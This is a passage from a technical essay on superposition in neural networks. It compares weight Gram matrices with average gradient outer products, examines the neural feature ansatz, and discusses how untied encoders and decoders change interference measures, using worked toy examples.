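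The Jacobian is [1, −1; 0, 0] at an input (a, 0), where only feature 1 is on, and [0, 0; −1, 1] at (0, a). In both cases J^T J = [1, −1; −1, 1], so G = H however often each feature occurs. Reconstruction is perfect, as the first worked example showed, but G and H both have −1 off the diagonal.

The derivative is correct, since adding a small amount ε of feature 2 to the input (a, 0) would lower output 1 to a − ε and leave output 2 at zero. But the data contain no such input. The overlap is therefore potential interference, which would occur if the features appeared together. Realised interference is the error that overlap causes on inputs that do occur. The ReLU removes the realised interference here by setting the absent feature's output to zero. The potential interference remains because adding the absent feature would still lower the active output.

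Now we keep the weights and change the data so that both features are always on, with independent strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The network outputs the difference between the strengths for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one. The expected squared error, summed over the two outputs, is 1/3, which is half the average squared length of the inputs. But exactly one output is on unless the strengths are equal, so J^T J is the same as before and G still equals H.

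Neither matrix can therefore distinguish data on which this network is perfect from data on which it performs badly. H does not depend on the data, and G depends on the data only through how often each output is on. Telling the two cases apart also requires knowing which features occur together, which the measure of effective interference in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* takes into account.

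Large overlaps can be particularly misleading in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on two pairs of features. When the members of each pair never occurred together, the networks put them in opposite directions, which gives them the largest possible overlap. When the members always occurred together, the networks tended to put them at right angles. In a larger network with ten hidden dimensions and two groups of ten features, where the features in each group occurred together, features in the same group were also nearly orthogonal. A large entry in H or G may therefore mean that two features can safely share a dimension because they never occur together.

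Ivanov and colleagues call this kind of sharing incidental interference. They distinguish it from structural interference, where related features, such as the days of the week, share a space because the network uses the relations between them. A single entry of either matrix doesn't show which kind of interference it measures.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact condition for when potential interference can become harmful. In their version of the toy network every feature is either 0 or 1, at most k features are on, and the only requirement is that each output be positive when its feature is on and zero when it is off. A suitable bias exists if and only if, for every feature i,

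(sum of the k largest positive overlaps with i) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps with i, ignoring their signs) < H_ii.

Up to k other features can push feature i's output up when it is off, but at most k − 1 others can pull it down when it is on. When k = 1, only one feature is on at a time, so negative overlaps are harmless in the sense that they drop out of the condition.

The antipodal pair satisfies the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, while the triangle satisfies it for k = 2. The earlier three-feature example fails at k = 2 because of the shared leak measured by G_12. Features 1 and 2 together raise output 3 to 1.41 before the bias, while feature 3 alone raises it only to 1, so no bias can turn the output off in the first case and leave it on in the second. G_12 therefore reflects a real problem even though H_12 is zero, provided that features 1 and 2 occur together.

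Even when the condition fails, most combinations of active features may still give correct outputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged as a tight frame in which every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. The condition guarantees correct outputs for any three active features. With four, an absent feature's output can rise to 4/7 and a present feature's can fall to 4/7, so no single threshold always separates them. But they also show a set of six active features that the network identifies correctly, because the positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

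This cancellation is common when features occur at random. For tight frames with small overlaps, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the network very probably identifies all the active features when their expected number is somewhat below m/log n. A guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features allows only about √m of them.

### Two formulas for the same network

Sun and colleagues did not always calculate G as H E[D_x] H. In the May version of their paper, they multiplied each entry of H² by the fraction of the data on which outputs i and j are both on. This gives a different matrix:

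E[J J^T] = E[D_x H² D_x].

The entries of JJᵀ compare the rows of the Jacobian J, so they measure how much two outputs depend on the same inputs. G compares the columns, which shows how much two inputs affect the same outputs. Without the ReLU, J is symmetric and both matrices equal H². With the ReLU, they can differ even though the weights are tied.

In the antipodal network the two outputs are never on together, so the matrix from the May formula is always diagonal. If each output is on half the time, the matrix is [1, 0; 0, 1], whereas G is [1, −1; −1, 1]. Sun and colleagues' definition at the time identified gradient superposition with nonzero off-diagonal entries, so by this calculation the simplest example of superposition had no gradient superposition. The off-diagonal entries stay zero even when both features are always on, so they don't reflect an absence of realised interference.

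| Data for the antipodal network | Expected squared error | H_12 | G_12 | Off-diagonal entry, May formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature on at a time | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both features always on | 1/3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The two matrices always have the same trace, but their norms can differ. In this example the norm is 2 for G and 1.41 for the May matrix. The norms also differ in the trained toy networks, for which both versions of the paper list the same test losses. For the networks trained on 500 examples, the off-diagonal energy and ratio in the May version imply a norm of about 350, while the October version gives F as 670. We would expect a larger F because these networks have only two hidden dimensions, so all the sensitivity in G lies along at most two directions, whereas the output-side matrix can spread the same total over many outputs that are on at different times.

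The May version also used an output-side matrix for its language models, a 64 × 64 matrix computed from random combinations of the logits. The May version's off-diagonal results for both kinds of network therefore measure overlap between outputs and are not directly comparable with the values of F in the October version.

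## Whether training makes weights and gradients agree

In the tied linear autoencoder, G equals H² because the same matrix W appears in both layers. In most networks, each layer has its own weights, and nothing in the architecture makes the weight Gram matrix resemble G. If the two match anyway, training is probably the reason. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that training makes them match.

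### The ansatz and its first tests

For layer l of a network, let W_l be the weights, h_l the layer's input, and J_l the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to h_l. The layerwise average gradient outer product is G_l = E[J_l^T J_l]. According to the ansatz, a trained network satisfies

W_l^T W_l ∝ G_l^α

for some power α > 0. Raising a symmetric matrix like G_l to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power.

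For the first layer, h_l is the network's own input, so G_1 is the end-to-end matrix G. For later layers, G_l compares the neurons that feed layer l and leaves out everything before them, so a close match in layer 4 is not evidence about G. At a linear output layer, the ansatz is automatically true with α = 1, because J_l is W_l.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the ansatz in 2022 with α = 1. In networks that classified photographs of faces, they measured the Pearson correlation between the entries of W_1^T W_1 and those of G. It was 0.970 for detecting neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlation was above 0.85. The version published in *Science* in 2024 also included tests on convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

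In the tabular tests, the first layer started near zero, and each layer's initial weights were subtracted before its Gram matrix was computed. The correlations therefore apply to the changes in the weights during training, but interference depends on the complete weights, including whatever remains of their random starting values.

Their proofs cover special cases, and the simplest has a single training example x and a single trainable layer that starts at zero. Every gradient step adds some column vector times x^T, so the weights always have the form W = u x^T, and W^T W is a multiple of x x^T. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is W^T v for some vector v. This gradient is a multiple of x, so its outer product with itself is also a multiple of x x^T, and the two matrices agree up to scale.

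### How the alignment develops

The chain rule gives a more general way to compare the matrices:

G_l = W_l^T K_l W_l,

where K_l is the average gradient outer product at the layer's output, before the nonlinearity. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, use this formula to separate trivial agreement from agreement that training creates. If K_l is a multiple of the identity matrix, the ansatz holds with α = 1 for any weights at all. This explains another theorem of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which the later layers are random and extremely wide. Such layers are, on average, equally sensitive to every neuron, so G matches W_1^T W_1 even if the first layer has learned nothing.

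In trained networks, K_l can be far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on the function x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1, with extra inputs that did not affect the function's value. They compared W_1^T W_1 with G by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries divided by the product of the two Frobenius norms, and equals 1 when the matrices are proportional. The similarity was 0.93, although the eigenvalues of K_1 were very uneven. It fell to 0.53 when they gave K_1 random eigenvectors but kept its eigenvalues, so much of the agreement came from how the original eigenvectors lined up with the weights.

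Their explanation starts from how gradient descent changes a layer. Let X hold the layer's inputs on n training examples, one per row, let A hold the gradients of the network's output at the layer's output, and let D be a diagonal matrix of the derivatives of the loss. Apart from the sign and the learning rate, the first change in the weights is ΔW = A^T D X. Since K_l is proportional to A^T A,

ΔW^T ΔW = X^T D (A A^T) D X

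ΔW^T K_l ΔW ∝ X^T D (A A^T)² D X.

The two right-hand sides differ only in the power of A A^T, the matrix that compares the gradients of different training examples. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two sides are often similar. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the similarity between them tends to 1 at the start of training for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and that some further conditions hold.

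The similarity can be low with other data. Beaglehole and colleagues built datasets whose inputs and labels make the two expressions differ, and the similarity at initialization fell about as much as their theory predicted.

The derivation also covers only ΔW, not the full weights W_0 + ΔW. When the initial weights W_0 were large, the Gram matrix of the full weights stayed close to the identity and the ansatz failed. Small initial weights gave a better match, as did a modified training rule that moved the first layer a fixed distance at every step.

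### An exact result for balanced linear networks

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove an exact version for linear networks f(x) = W_L ... W_2 W_1 x with two or more layers. Their condition is that adjacent layers are balanced:

W_l W_l^T = W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1}.

The left side contains the inner products between the incoming weights of each pair of hidden neurons, and the right side contains the inner products between their outgoing weights. The tied autoencoder is always balanced because W_1 = W and W_2 = W^T, so both sides equal WW^T.

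In a balanced linear network, W_1^T W_1 = G^(1/L). The proof works by collapsing the product from the inside. The Jacobian is W_L ... W_1 at every input, so with three layers

G = W_1^T W_2^T (W_3^T W_3) W_2 W_1

= W_1^T W_2^T (W_2 W_2^T) W_2 W_1

= W_1^T (W_2^T W_2)² W_1

= W_1^T (W_1 W_1^T)² W_1

= (W_1^T W_1)³.

The second line uses the balance between layers 2 and 3, and the fourth uses the balance between layers 1 and 2. The other steps only regroup the factors. Each additional layer raises the power by one, so L layers give G = (W_1^T W_1)^L. Taking the L-th root completes the proof.

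With two layers the power is 1/2, as in the tied autoencoder. Applying the same argument to layers l to L gives W_l^T W_l = G_l^(1/(L − l + 1)), so the power rises from 1/L at the first layer to 1 at the last. No single value of α fits every layer, and comparisons of G between networks of different depths must account for the exponent.

Whether layers are balanced depends on how training starts and on weight decay. Suppose training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and let M be the derivative of the loss with respect to the whole product W_L ... W_1. Then

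dW_l/dt = −(W_L ... W_{l+1})^T M (W_{l−1} ... W_1)^T.

Multiplying dW_l/dt on the right by W_l^T gives the same matrix as multiplying dW_{l+1}/dt on the left by W_{l+1}^T. Adding that matrix to its transpose gives the rate of change of both W_l W_l^T and W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1}, so their difference never changes. A network that starts balanced therefore satisfies the 1/L relation throughout training, even before it has learned anything, while an unbalanced network keeps its initial imbalance.

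Weight decay of strength λ removes the imbalance. It adds −λW_l to each layer's rate of change, so the difference between the two sides shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). Tansley and colleagues show that the gap between G and (W_1^T W_1)^L shrinks at this rate too. They guarantee only that the gap between G^(1/L) and W_1^T W_1 shrinks at the rate e^(−2λt/L), which is slower in deeper networks.

Real training takes finite steps, so they also ran experiments. Their networks had 20 inputs and two to five linear layers of width 64, followed by a ReLU layer. They computed G for the linear part alone. The table gives the final cosine similarity between W_1^T W_1 and G^(1/L) for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum on a target function that depended on all 20 input directions.

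| Linear layers | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without the similarity before training. In a related experiment with the same five-layer shape, it was already 0.915 before training, because random weights put both matrices fairly close to a multiple of the identity, and it rose to 1.000 during training. A final value of 0.83 is therefore not evidence of alignment, and training may even have reduced the similarity.

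Stronger weight decay helps, but it can also prevent learning. When Tansley and colleagues switched to a target built from Gaussian functions, a decay of 0.01 drove the weights towards zero and the networks did not learn the target.

### Where nonlinear networks depart from it

Tansley and colleagues also give a small nonlinear counterexample. The function is

f(x) = ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2),

and the inputs are equally likely to fall in each of the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons and W = [1, 0; 0, 1] computes it exactly. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input is positive half the time, and both are positive a quarter of the time, so

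W^T W = [1, 0; 0, 1]

G = (1/4) [2, 1; 1, 2].

The eigenvalues of G are 3/4 and 1/4, and no positive power makes them equal. The eigenvalues of W^T W are equal, so the ansatz fails for every positive α. The only other way for two hidden neurons without biases to compute f is to rescale each neuron's weights, which leaves W^T W diagonal.

Each input has its own hidden neuron in this network, so the inputs do not interfere in the hidden layer. G_12 is positive because the output adds the two neurons, as the task requires.

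A wider network can satisfy the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues add a third hidden neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0, so it has no effect on the output. W^T W is then [2, 1; 1, 2], which is 4G, so the ansatz holds with α = 1. This example shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Weight decay would favour removing the new neuron because it adds to the penalty without reducing the error.

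A weaker form of agreement would require only that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) tests this with the commutator G_l W_l^T W_l − W_l^T W_l G_l, which is zero exactly when the matrices share a full set of eigenvectors. It is zero for the two-neuron network, because W^T W is the identity matrix, which commutes with every matrix. If we double the first neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight, the function and G stay the same, but W^T W becomes [4, 0; 0, 1] and the commutator has off-diagonal entries of −0.75 and 0.75. So even this weaker test depends on how the network divides its scale between layers.

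Nyström also found that successful training does not guarantee alignment. In synthetic experiments, the error fell by a factor of about a thousand, but the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of active neurons did not shrink with it. In the interior layers of deeper networks, large sources of misalignment partly cancelled each other, so the total was small. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and the scale.

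Uneven data can produce a much larger disagreement. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, trained a two-layer network with squared activations on the target 0.02x_1x_2 + x_3x_4. About one in 100,000 examples had random values, and the rest were all the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the gradient of the target is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so G is largest for the first two inputs. The weights are largest for the last two, because the network needs larger weights to produce the larger term. After training, the cosine similarity between W^T W and G was below 0.068. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed power of G, some choice of data and weight decay makes its similarity to W^T W arbitrarily small.

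The example is deliberately extreme, but it is relevant to superposition, which is most useful when features are rare. A rare feature can take up a large share of the weights and still contribute little to G, because G is an average over the data.

### Alternatives to the ansatz

Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose replacing the ansatz with a relation that follows from the end of training itself. When training with weight decay has converged, the derivative of the total loss with respect to W is zero:

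λW + (1/n) Σ_i a_i h_i^T = 0,

where h_i is the layer's input on example i and a_i is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Multiplying on the left by W^T turns a_i into g_i, the gradient of the loss at the layer's input, and rearranging gives

W^T W = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i g_i h_i^T.

This equation, the features at convergence theorem, has no adjustable exponent and applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In the example with uneven data, its right-hand side had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with W^T W. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side also generally matched the final weights better than G_l did. However, the theorem requires weight decay, and the right-hand side's correlation with the weights was low for most of training, rising sharply only near the end.

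The theorem may also explain why the ansatz often works. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that for a class of kernel methods, which predict by comparing new inputs with the training examples, the theorem and the ansatz both lead to sums over the same pairs of examples, but with different weightings. On an arithmetic task, the two weightings were nearly proportional. On 120 tabular datasets, a kernel method that chose its features using the theorem averaged 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.1% using the ansatz and 83.7% with no feature learning.

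Still, G cannot replace the right-hand side of the theorem, because G contains only gradients. Each term on the right-hand side multiplies a gradient by an activation, so the sum depends on which inputs were active when the loss was sensitive to them. Similar information was missing for the antipodal pair, where neither H nor G showed whether the two features occurred together.

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, object that the ansatz depends on an arbitrary choice of outputs. Take a network with two outputs and G = [1, 0; 0, 1]. If we multiply the second output by 10 and have the loss divide it by 10, the weights train exactly as before, but G becomes [1, 0; 0, 100]. W^T W is the same in both cases, so it cannot be proportional to the same power of both matrices. The gradients of the loss also stay the same, so Ziyin and colleagues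 use those instead.

They also conjecture that the average outer product of the activations, that of the loss gradients, and the Gram matrix of the weights become proportional to one another at the input of each layer, and that the corresponding three matrices do the same at its output. In their derivation, noise in the gradient steps enlarges the activations and weight decay shrinks them, and the matrices align when the two effects balance. The proof assumes that training has settled and that the lengths of the activation and gradient vectors vary little between examples.

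If all six relations hold, the nonzero eigenvalues of the weight Gram matrix must be equal. That is the tight-frame condition under which G was proportional to H in the tied linear autoencoder. Every power of such a matrix is proportional to the matrix itself, so the choice of α would no longer matter.

Ziyin and colleagues do not expect ordinary training to make all of the relations hold, because random batches of data keep the weights moving. They prove that when only some hold, power laws relate the matrices. In a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, the eigenvalues for the activations scaled roughly as the third power of those for the gradients in the first layer, as the second power in the second layer, and in direct proportion in later layers.

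Boix-Adsera and colleagues also tested the relation between weights and loss gradients. At convergence, it generally matched the weights less closely than their own relation did. It also concerns a different quantity from G. When a network fits its data perfectly, the gradients of a squared-error loss vanish, but the network's outputs may still be as sensitive to its inputs as before.

### From weights to gradients

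The ansatz relates whole matrices, not individual overlaps, so even where it holds exactly, features at right angles in the weights can overlap in the gradients if the power is not 1. The three-feature example in the tied linear autoencoder was perfectly balanced, yet H_12 was zero and G_12 was 0.5.

High correlations are also weaker evidence about overlap than they appear. We can extend the counterexample to 100 inputs with independent signs, each with its own hidden neuron, and an output that sums all the neurons. W^T W is then the identity, while G has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else. Each entry of G is a quarter of the corresponding entry of W^T W, plus a quarter. Pearson correlation doesn't change under positive scaling or adding a constant, so it is exactly 1. But the cosine similarity is 0.20, and the off-diagonal ratio is 0 for W^T W and 0.96 for G.

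The correlation can therefore be near 1 even when one matrix shows that inputs overlap and the other shows that they don't. The correlations in the face networks were not meaningless, though, since the top eigenvectors of the two matrices also looked the same.

The ansatz faces a further obstacle in language models. In the byte-level models of Sun and colleagues, the first layer embeds each position separately, so W_1^T W_1 and its powers have zeros in all entries for bytes at different positions. G will generally have nonzero entries there, because the prediction depends on several bytes together. Tests of the ansatz in transformers avoid this problem by averaging over token positions, as Beaglehole and colleagues describe, but the resulting matrix is much smaller than the one whose norm is F.

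The ansatz supports the inference that if a network began with small weights or trained long enough with weight decay, the input directions its first layer amplifies will often be the ones to which its outputs are most sensitive. To infer interference between particular features, one also needs to know the feature directions and how later layers combine them. Sun and colleagues present gradient superposition as a complement to dictionaries of features in activation space, which is easier to defend than treating G as a restatement of the weights.

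## What changes when encoder and decoder are separate

In an untied network it is not obvious which weight matrix to compare with G. A linear network with separate weights computes f(x) = UWx, where W writes n features into m hidden dimensions and each row of U reads one output back. The Jacobian is UW at every input, so

G = (UW)^T (UW) = W^T U^T U W.

Three products of the weights could take the place of H:

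- W^T W, the encoder Gram matrix, compares the directions along which the network writes its features.
- U U^T, the decoder Gram matrix, compares the directions along which it reads its outputs.
- UW compares reading directions with writing directions. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount that feature j contributes to output i.

With tied weights, all three equal H. Shi and colleagues show that with untied weights, a better decoder can lower the error of a linear read-out while W^T W stays fixed. For five uncorrelated features of variance 1 arranged as a pentagon, the expected squared error is 7.5 for the tied linear read-out and 3 for the best untied one. But that best decoder is 0.4W^T, so it shrinks the signal and the leaks by the same factor.

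### Changing the weights without changing the function

Let A be any invertible m × m matrix. If we replace W by AW and U by UA^-1, the product is UA^-1AW = UW, so the network computes the same function and G stays the same. But the encoder Gram matrix changes from W^T W to W^T A^T A W, which can be very different.

The triangle of three features in a plane, with all overlaps equal to −1/2, is a tied network to begin with. The following weights compute the same function:

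W = [1, 0, −1; 0, 1, −1]

U = [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1; −0.5, −0.5].

UW is still the triangle's H, with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, so the two networks give the same output for every input. This remains true if both have the same bias and a ReLU after the decoder, because these act only on UWx. But in the new encoder, features 1 and 2 are at right angles, and each is at 135 degrees to feature 3. Measured by the encoder Gram matrix, features 1 and 2 interfere in the original network but not in this one.

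Tying the weights removes most of this freedom, because the new decoder UA^-1 must be the transpose of the new encoder AW. This requires W^T A^-1 = W^T A^T. If the feature directions span the hidden space, A^-1 must equal A^T, so A must be a rotation or a reflection, which leaves W^T W unchanged. The weight measure is therefore well defined in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues but becomes ambiguous when the weights are untied.

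In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) turn this into the general rule that if a change of weights preserves the function but alters some quantity, that quantity is a property of the chosen weights, not of the model. They also explain why UW is unaffected. Writing directions change by A and reading directions by the inverse transpose of A, so the changes cancel when we multiply a reading direction by a writing direction, but not when we multiply two writing directions.

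The rank of W^T W stays the same under any invertible A. Elhage and colleagues define superposition by rank, as the case where W^T W is not invertible, so whether a layer holds more features than dimensions does not depend on the coordinates. Two features in exactly opposite directions also remain opposite. The overlap between any other pair, which is usually what researchers want to know, depends on A.

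The same freedom exists inside language models. An attention head scores pairs of tokens by the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, so transforming the queries by an invertible matrix A and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that reduces memory use by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard the keys of different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Many models encode positions by rotating the queries and keys, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

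A ReLU in the hidden layer restricts A much more, because the network generally computes the same function only if A rescales neurons by positive factors or reorders them. Even rescaling can make features overlap. If two neurons have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) from two features, doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights raises the cosine between the features from 0 to 0.6.

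Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in those weights are facts about that network. But they ask anyone who draws wider conclusions from the angles to check that they recur across random seeds and training runs. There is some reason to expect that they will. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that although the training objective does not single out ordinary angles, gradient descent can favour weights in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal. That argument depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training reaches, so it has to be tested for each kind of network.

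### Overlap that the decoder removes

The simplest case against the encoder Gram matrix has two features in two dimensions. The network writes them along unit directions 60 degrees apart and reads them with the inverse matrix:

W = [1, 0.5; 0, 0.87]

U = W^-1 = [1, −0.58; 0, 1.15].

Each feature's reading direction is at right angles to the other feature's writing direction. UW and G are both the identity, and the network returns every input exactly. The features do not interfere, but their overlap in W^T W is 0.5 and the corresponding cosine in U U^T is −0.5, so the two Gram matrices suggest interference of opposite signs.

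This network has no superposition in the strict sense, since it has as many dimensions as features. With more features than dimensions, no decoder can make UW the identity, but one can approximately invert the encoder if only a few features are active at once. Any two directions of the triangle are independent, so some decoder separates that pair perfectly. However, the direction that reads feature 1 without interference from feature 2 differs from the one that reads it without interference from feature 3, so a single decoder cannot avoid both.

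Sparse autoencoders trained on a real language model make this compromise. They run in the opposite order to the toy autoencoder, because the encoder reads features from an activation vector and the decoder writes them back. Overlap between decoder directions therefore corresponds to W^T W, and the products of encoder and decoder directions correspond to UW. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* compares tied and untied sparse autoencoders trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 40 are active at a time.

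In the tied version with unit-length directions and no bias, features that were often strongly active together had overlaps near zero. Untying let many such pairs overlap positively, while the products between their encoder and decoder directions stayed close to zero, as in an approximate form of the 60-degree example. The overlaps were large enough that, in the untied versions, the absolute values of the terms from pairs of features summed to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. Adding a bias or letting encoder directions vary in length also allowed positive overlap, so it does not require separate directions.

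An encoder and decoder trained separately can still learn nearly the same directions. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a toy network with 100 input features and separately learned encoder and decoder matrices. The trained decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, the nearest thing to an inverse when none exists. Replacing the decoder with this pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%. Because the features overlapped little, the pseudoinverse was close to a scaled transpose of the encoder, so the network was almost tied. W^T W would be a reasonable guide to interference in this case, but confirming that requires comparing it with the decoder.

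Comparing two networks raises a related problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) trains encoder–decoder pairs on the same sparse features and finds that their activations can look poorly aligned even when the networks hold the same information, because they encode the features differently.

### Overlap that the task requires

G fails on a different example. Let the network write two features at right angles and have one output add them:

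W = [1, 0; 0, 1]

U = [1, 1].

Here W^T W is the identity, but G = [1, 1; 1, 1]. If the task is to add the features, the network does it perfectly, without interference. But if the task is to report feature 1 alone, feature 2 interferes with the output at full strength. G is the same in both cases because it depends only on the function the network computes, not on the task.

Gradient superposition is hard to avoid in networks with few outputs. In a linear network with a single output, each off-diagonal entry of G is the product of the output's sensitivities to two inputs, so the entry is nonzero whenever both inputs affect the output. A classifier that uses several pieces of evidence would therefore show gradient superposition even if it stored them without overlap.

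In *Law of Neural Interaction*, Sun and colleagues treat some of this overlap as useful computation. They interpret a high off-diagonal ratio as a sign that the network has found structure it can reuse across inputs, and they call a high ratio combined with low off-diagonal energy "benign superposition". In the toy autoencoder, however, every off-diagonal entry of H is a departure from the task of returning each feature to its own output. The two uses of "superposition" therefore differ in what counts as superposition, as well as in where it is measured.

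Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty with another gradient measure in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. They trained untied networks with 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of six features. For each input, they multiplied every hidden neuron's activation by the gradient of an output with respect to that activation, then summed the positive and negative results separately. With 12 neurons, each feature contributed only to its own output. With fewer neurons, features also made large positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs, and the negative contributions kept those outputs from switching on.

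Hamblin and colleagues then trained networks on exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both inputs were on, large positive and negative contributions appeared even in a network with enough neurons to keep the pairs separate. The negative contribution in that network is part of the computation, because it cancels the output that either input would produce alone. The researchers could distinguish this cancellation from interference because they knew which inputs each output should depend on.

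They had no such knowledge for InceptionV1, the image classifier, so they looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that interference should affect many features at once. In deeper layers, the images with the largest contributions to one feature did tend to have large contributions to others, but an image property that many features legitimately use would have the same effect.

G can also miss interference. Suppose a network should reconstruct two features but swaps them, returning (x_2, x_1). Each output depends entirely on the wrong feature, but G is still the identity. Any rotation of the outputs leaves G unchanged, because G measures how much the outputs move together, not which outputs move.

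### Repairing the two measures

One can still measure angles between features by replacing the ordinary inner product with one that does not depend on A. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, do this for the last step of a language model. The probability of a word y is proportional to exp(λ^T γ_y), where λ is a vector for the preceding text and γ_y is a vector for the word. Transforming every γ by A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A preserves all the probabilities, so the training objective does not determine the inner product.

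Their solution is to require that concepts which can vary freely be orthogonal. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and derive a family of suitable inner products with one free number for every dimension. They have no principle for choosing those numbers, and use the simplest member of the family:

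⟨a, b⟩ = a^T Cov(γ)^-1 b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. If A transforms the vectors, the covariance changes too, and the result is the same as before. In LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this "causal inner product", and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms.

However, this kind of correction can remove overlap whether or not the network does. In the 60-degree example, suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The covariance of the hidden layer is then proportional to WW^T. Using its inverse as the inner product gives overlaps of W^T (WW^T)^-1 W, up to scale, which is the identity for any invertible W. The features would therefore count as orthogonal even if the decoder were W^T, which would leak half of each feature's strength into the other's output.

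*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes the published evidence, reporting that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. This matters for later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which arranges the causal inner products between concepts in a matrix and treats near-zero entries as a sign that the concepts are separable.

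Park and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment. Moving λ along the direction for gender raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king". This tests whether changing one concept affects the read-out of another, which measuring an angle alone does not. Their experiments cover only the model's final representation.

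A simpler fix is to use the product UW. It is the identity matrix in the 60-degree example, [1, 1] in the sum and [0, 1; 1, 0] in the swap, so it describes all three networks correctly, and it does not depend on A. But in a linear network UW is also the Jacobian J, so the best weight measure is also a gradient measure. It differs from G because squaring J to get G discards the information about which output is which.

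On the gradient side, the remedy for the sum is to compare the network with the function it is meant to compute. If J* is the Jacobian of that target function, the unwanted part of the response is

E[(J − J*)^T (J − J*)].

When the task is to add the features, J* = [1, 1] and this matrix is zero. When the task is to report feature 1, J* = [1, 0] and the matrix is [0, 0; 0, 1], which isolates the unwanted effect of feature 2. The subtraction has to come before the squaring because, in the swapped network, G and its counterpart for the target are both the identity. Subtracting one from the other would give zero, whereas the matrix above is [2, −2; −2, 2].

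For reconstruction, J* is the identity, and the formula compares UW with the identity, so the two repairs lead to the same calculation. The trace of the resulting matrix is the expected squared error of the linear network if the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. The remaining obstacle is that the calculation requires a target whose derivatives we know. Toy networks have such a target, but nobody can write down a language model's ideal response to a small change in each input.

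### Hidden ReLUs and asymmetric storage

UW is no longer the Jacobian when the hidden layer has a ReLU. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. Here UW = 1 − 1 = 0, as if x had no effect on the output, because UW adds the contributions of both hidden units even though only one is active at a time. The actual derivative is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of x, so its average square, G, is 1.

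Elhage and colleagues trained untied networks on this task with many features, and point out that neither the product of the two weight matrices nor the columns of the encoder are enough to understand them. In one of these networks they found an arrangement that they call asymmetric superposition. A neuron that stores two features symmetrically might have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. In the asymmetric version the incoming weights are 2 and −1/2, and the outgoing weights are the reciprocals, 1/2 and 2. While the neuron is on, its contribution to the Jacobian is

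[1/2; 2] [2, −1/2] = [1, −1/4; 4, −1].

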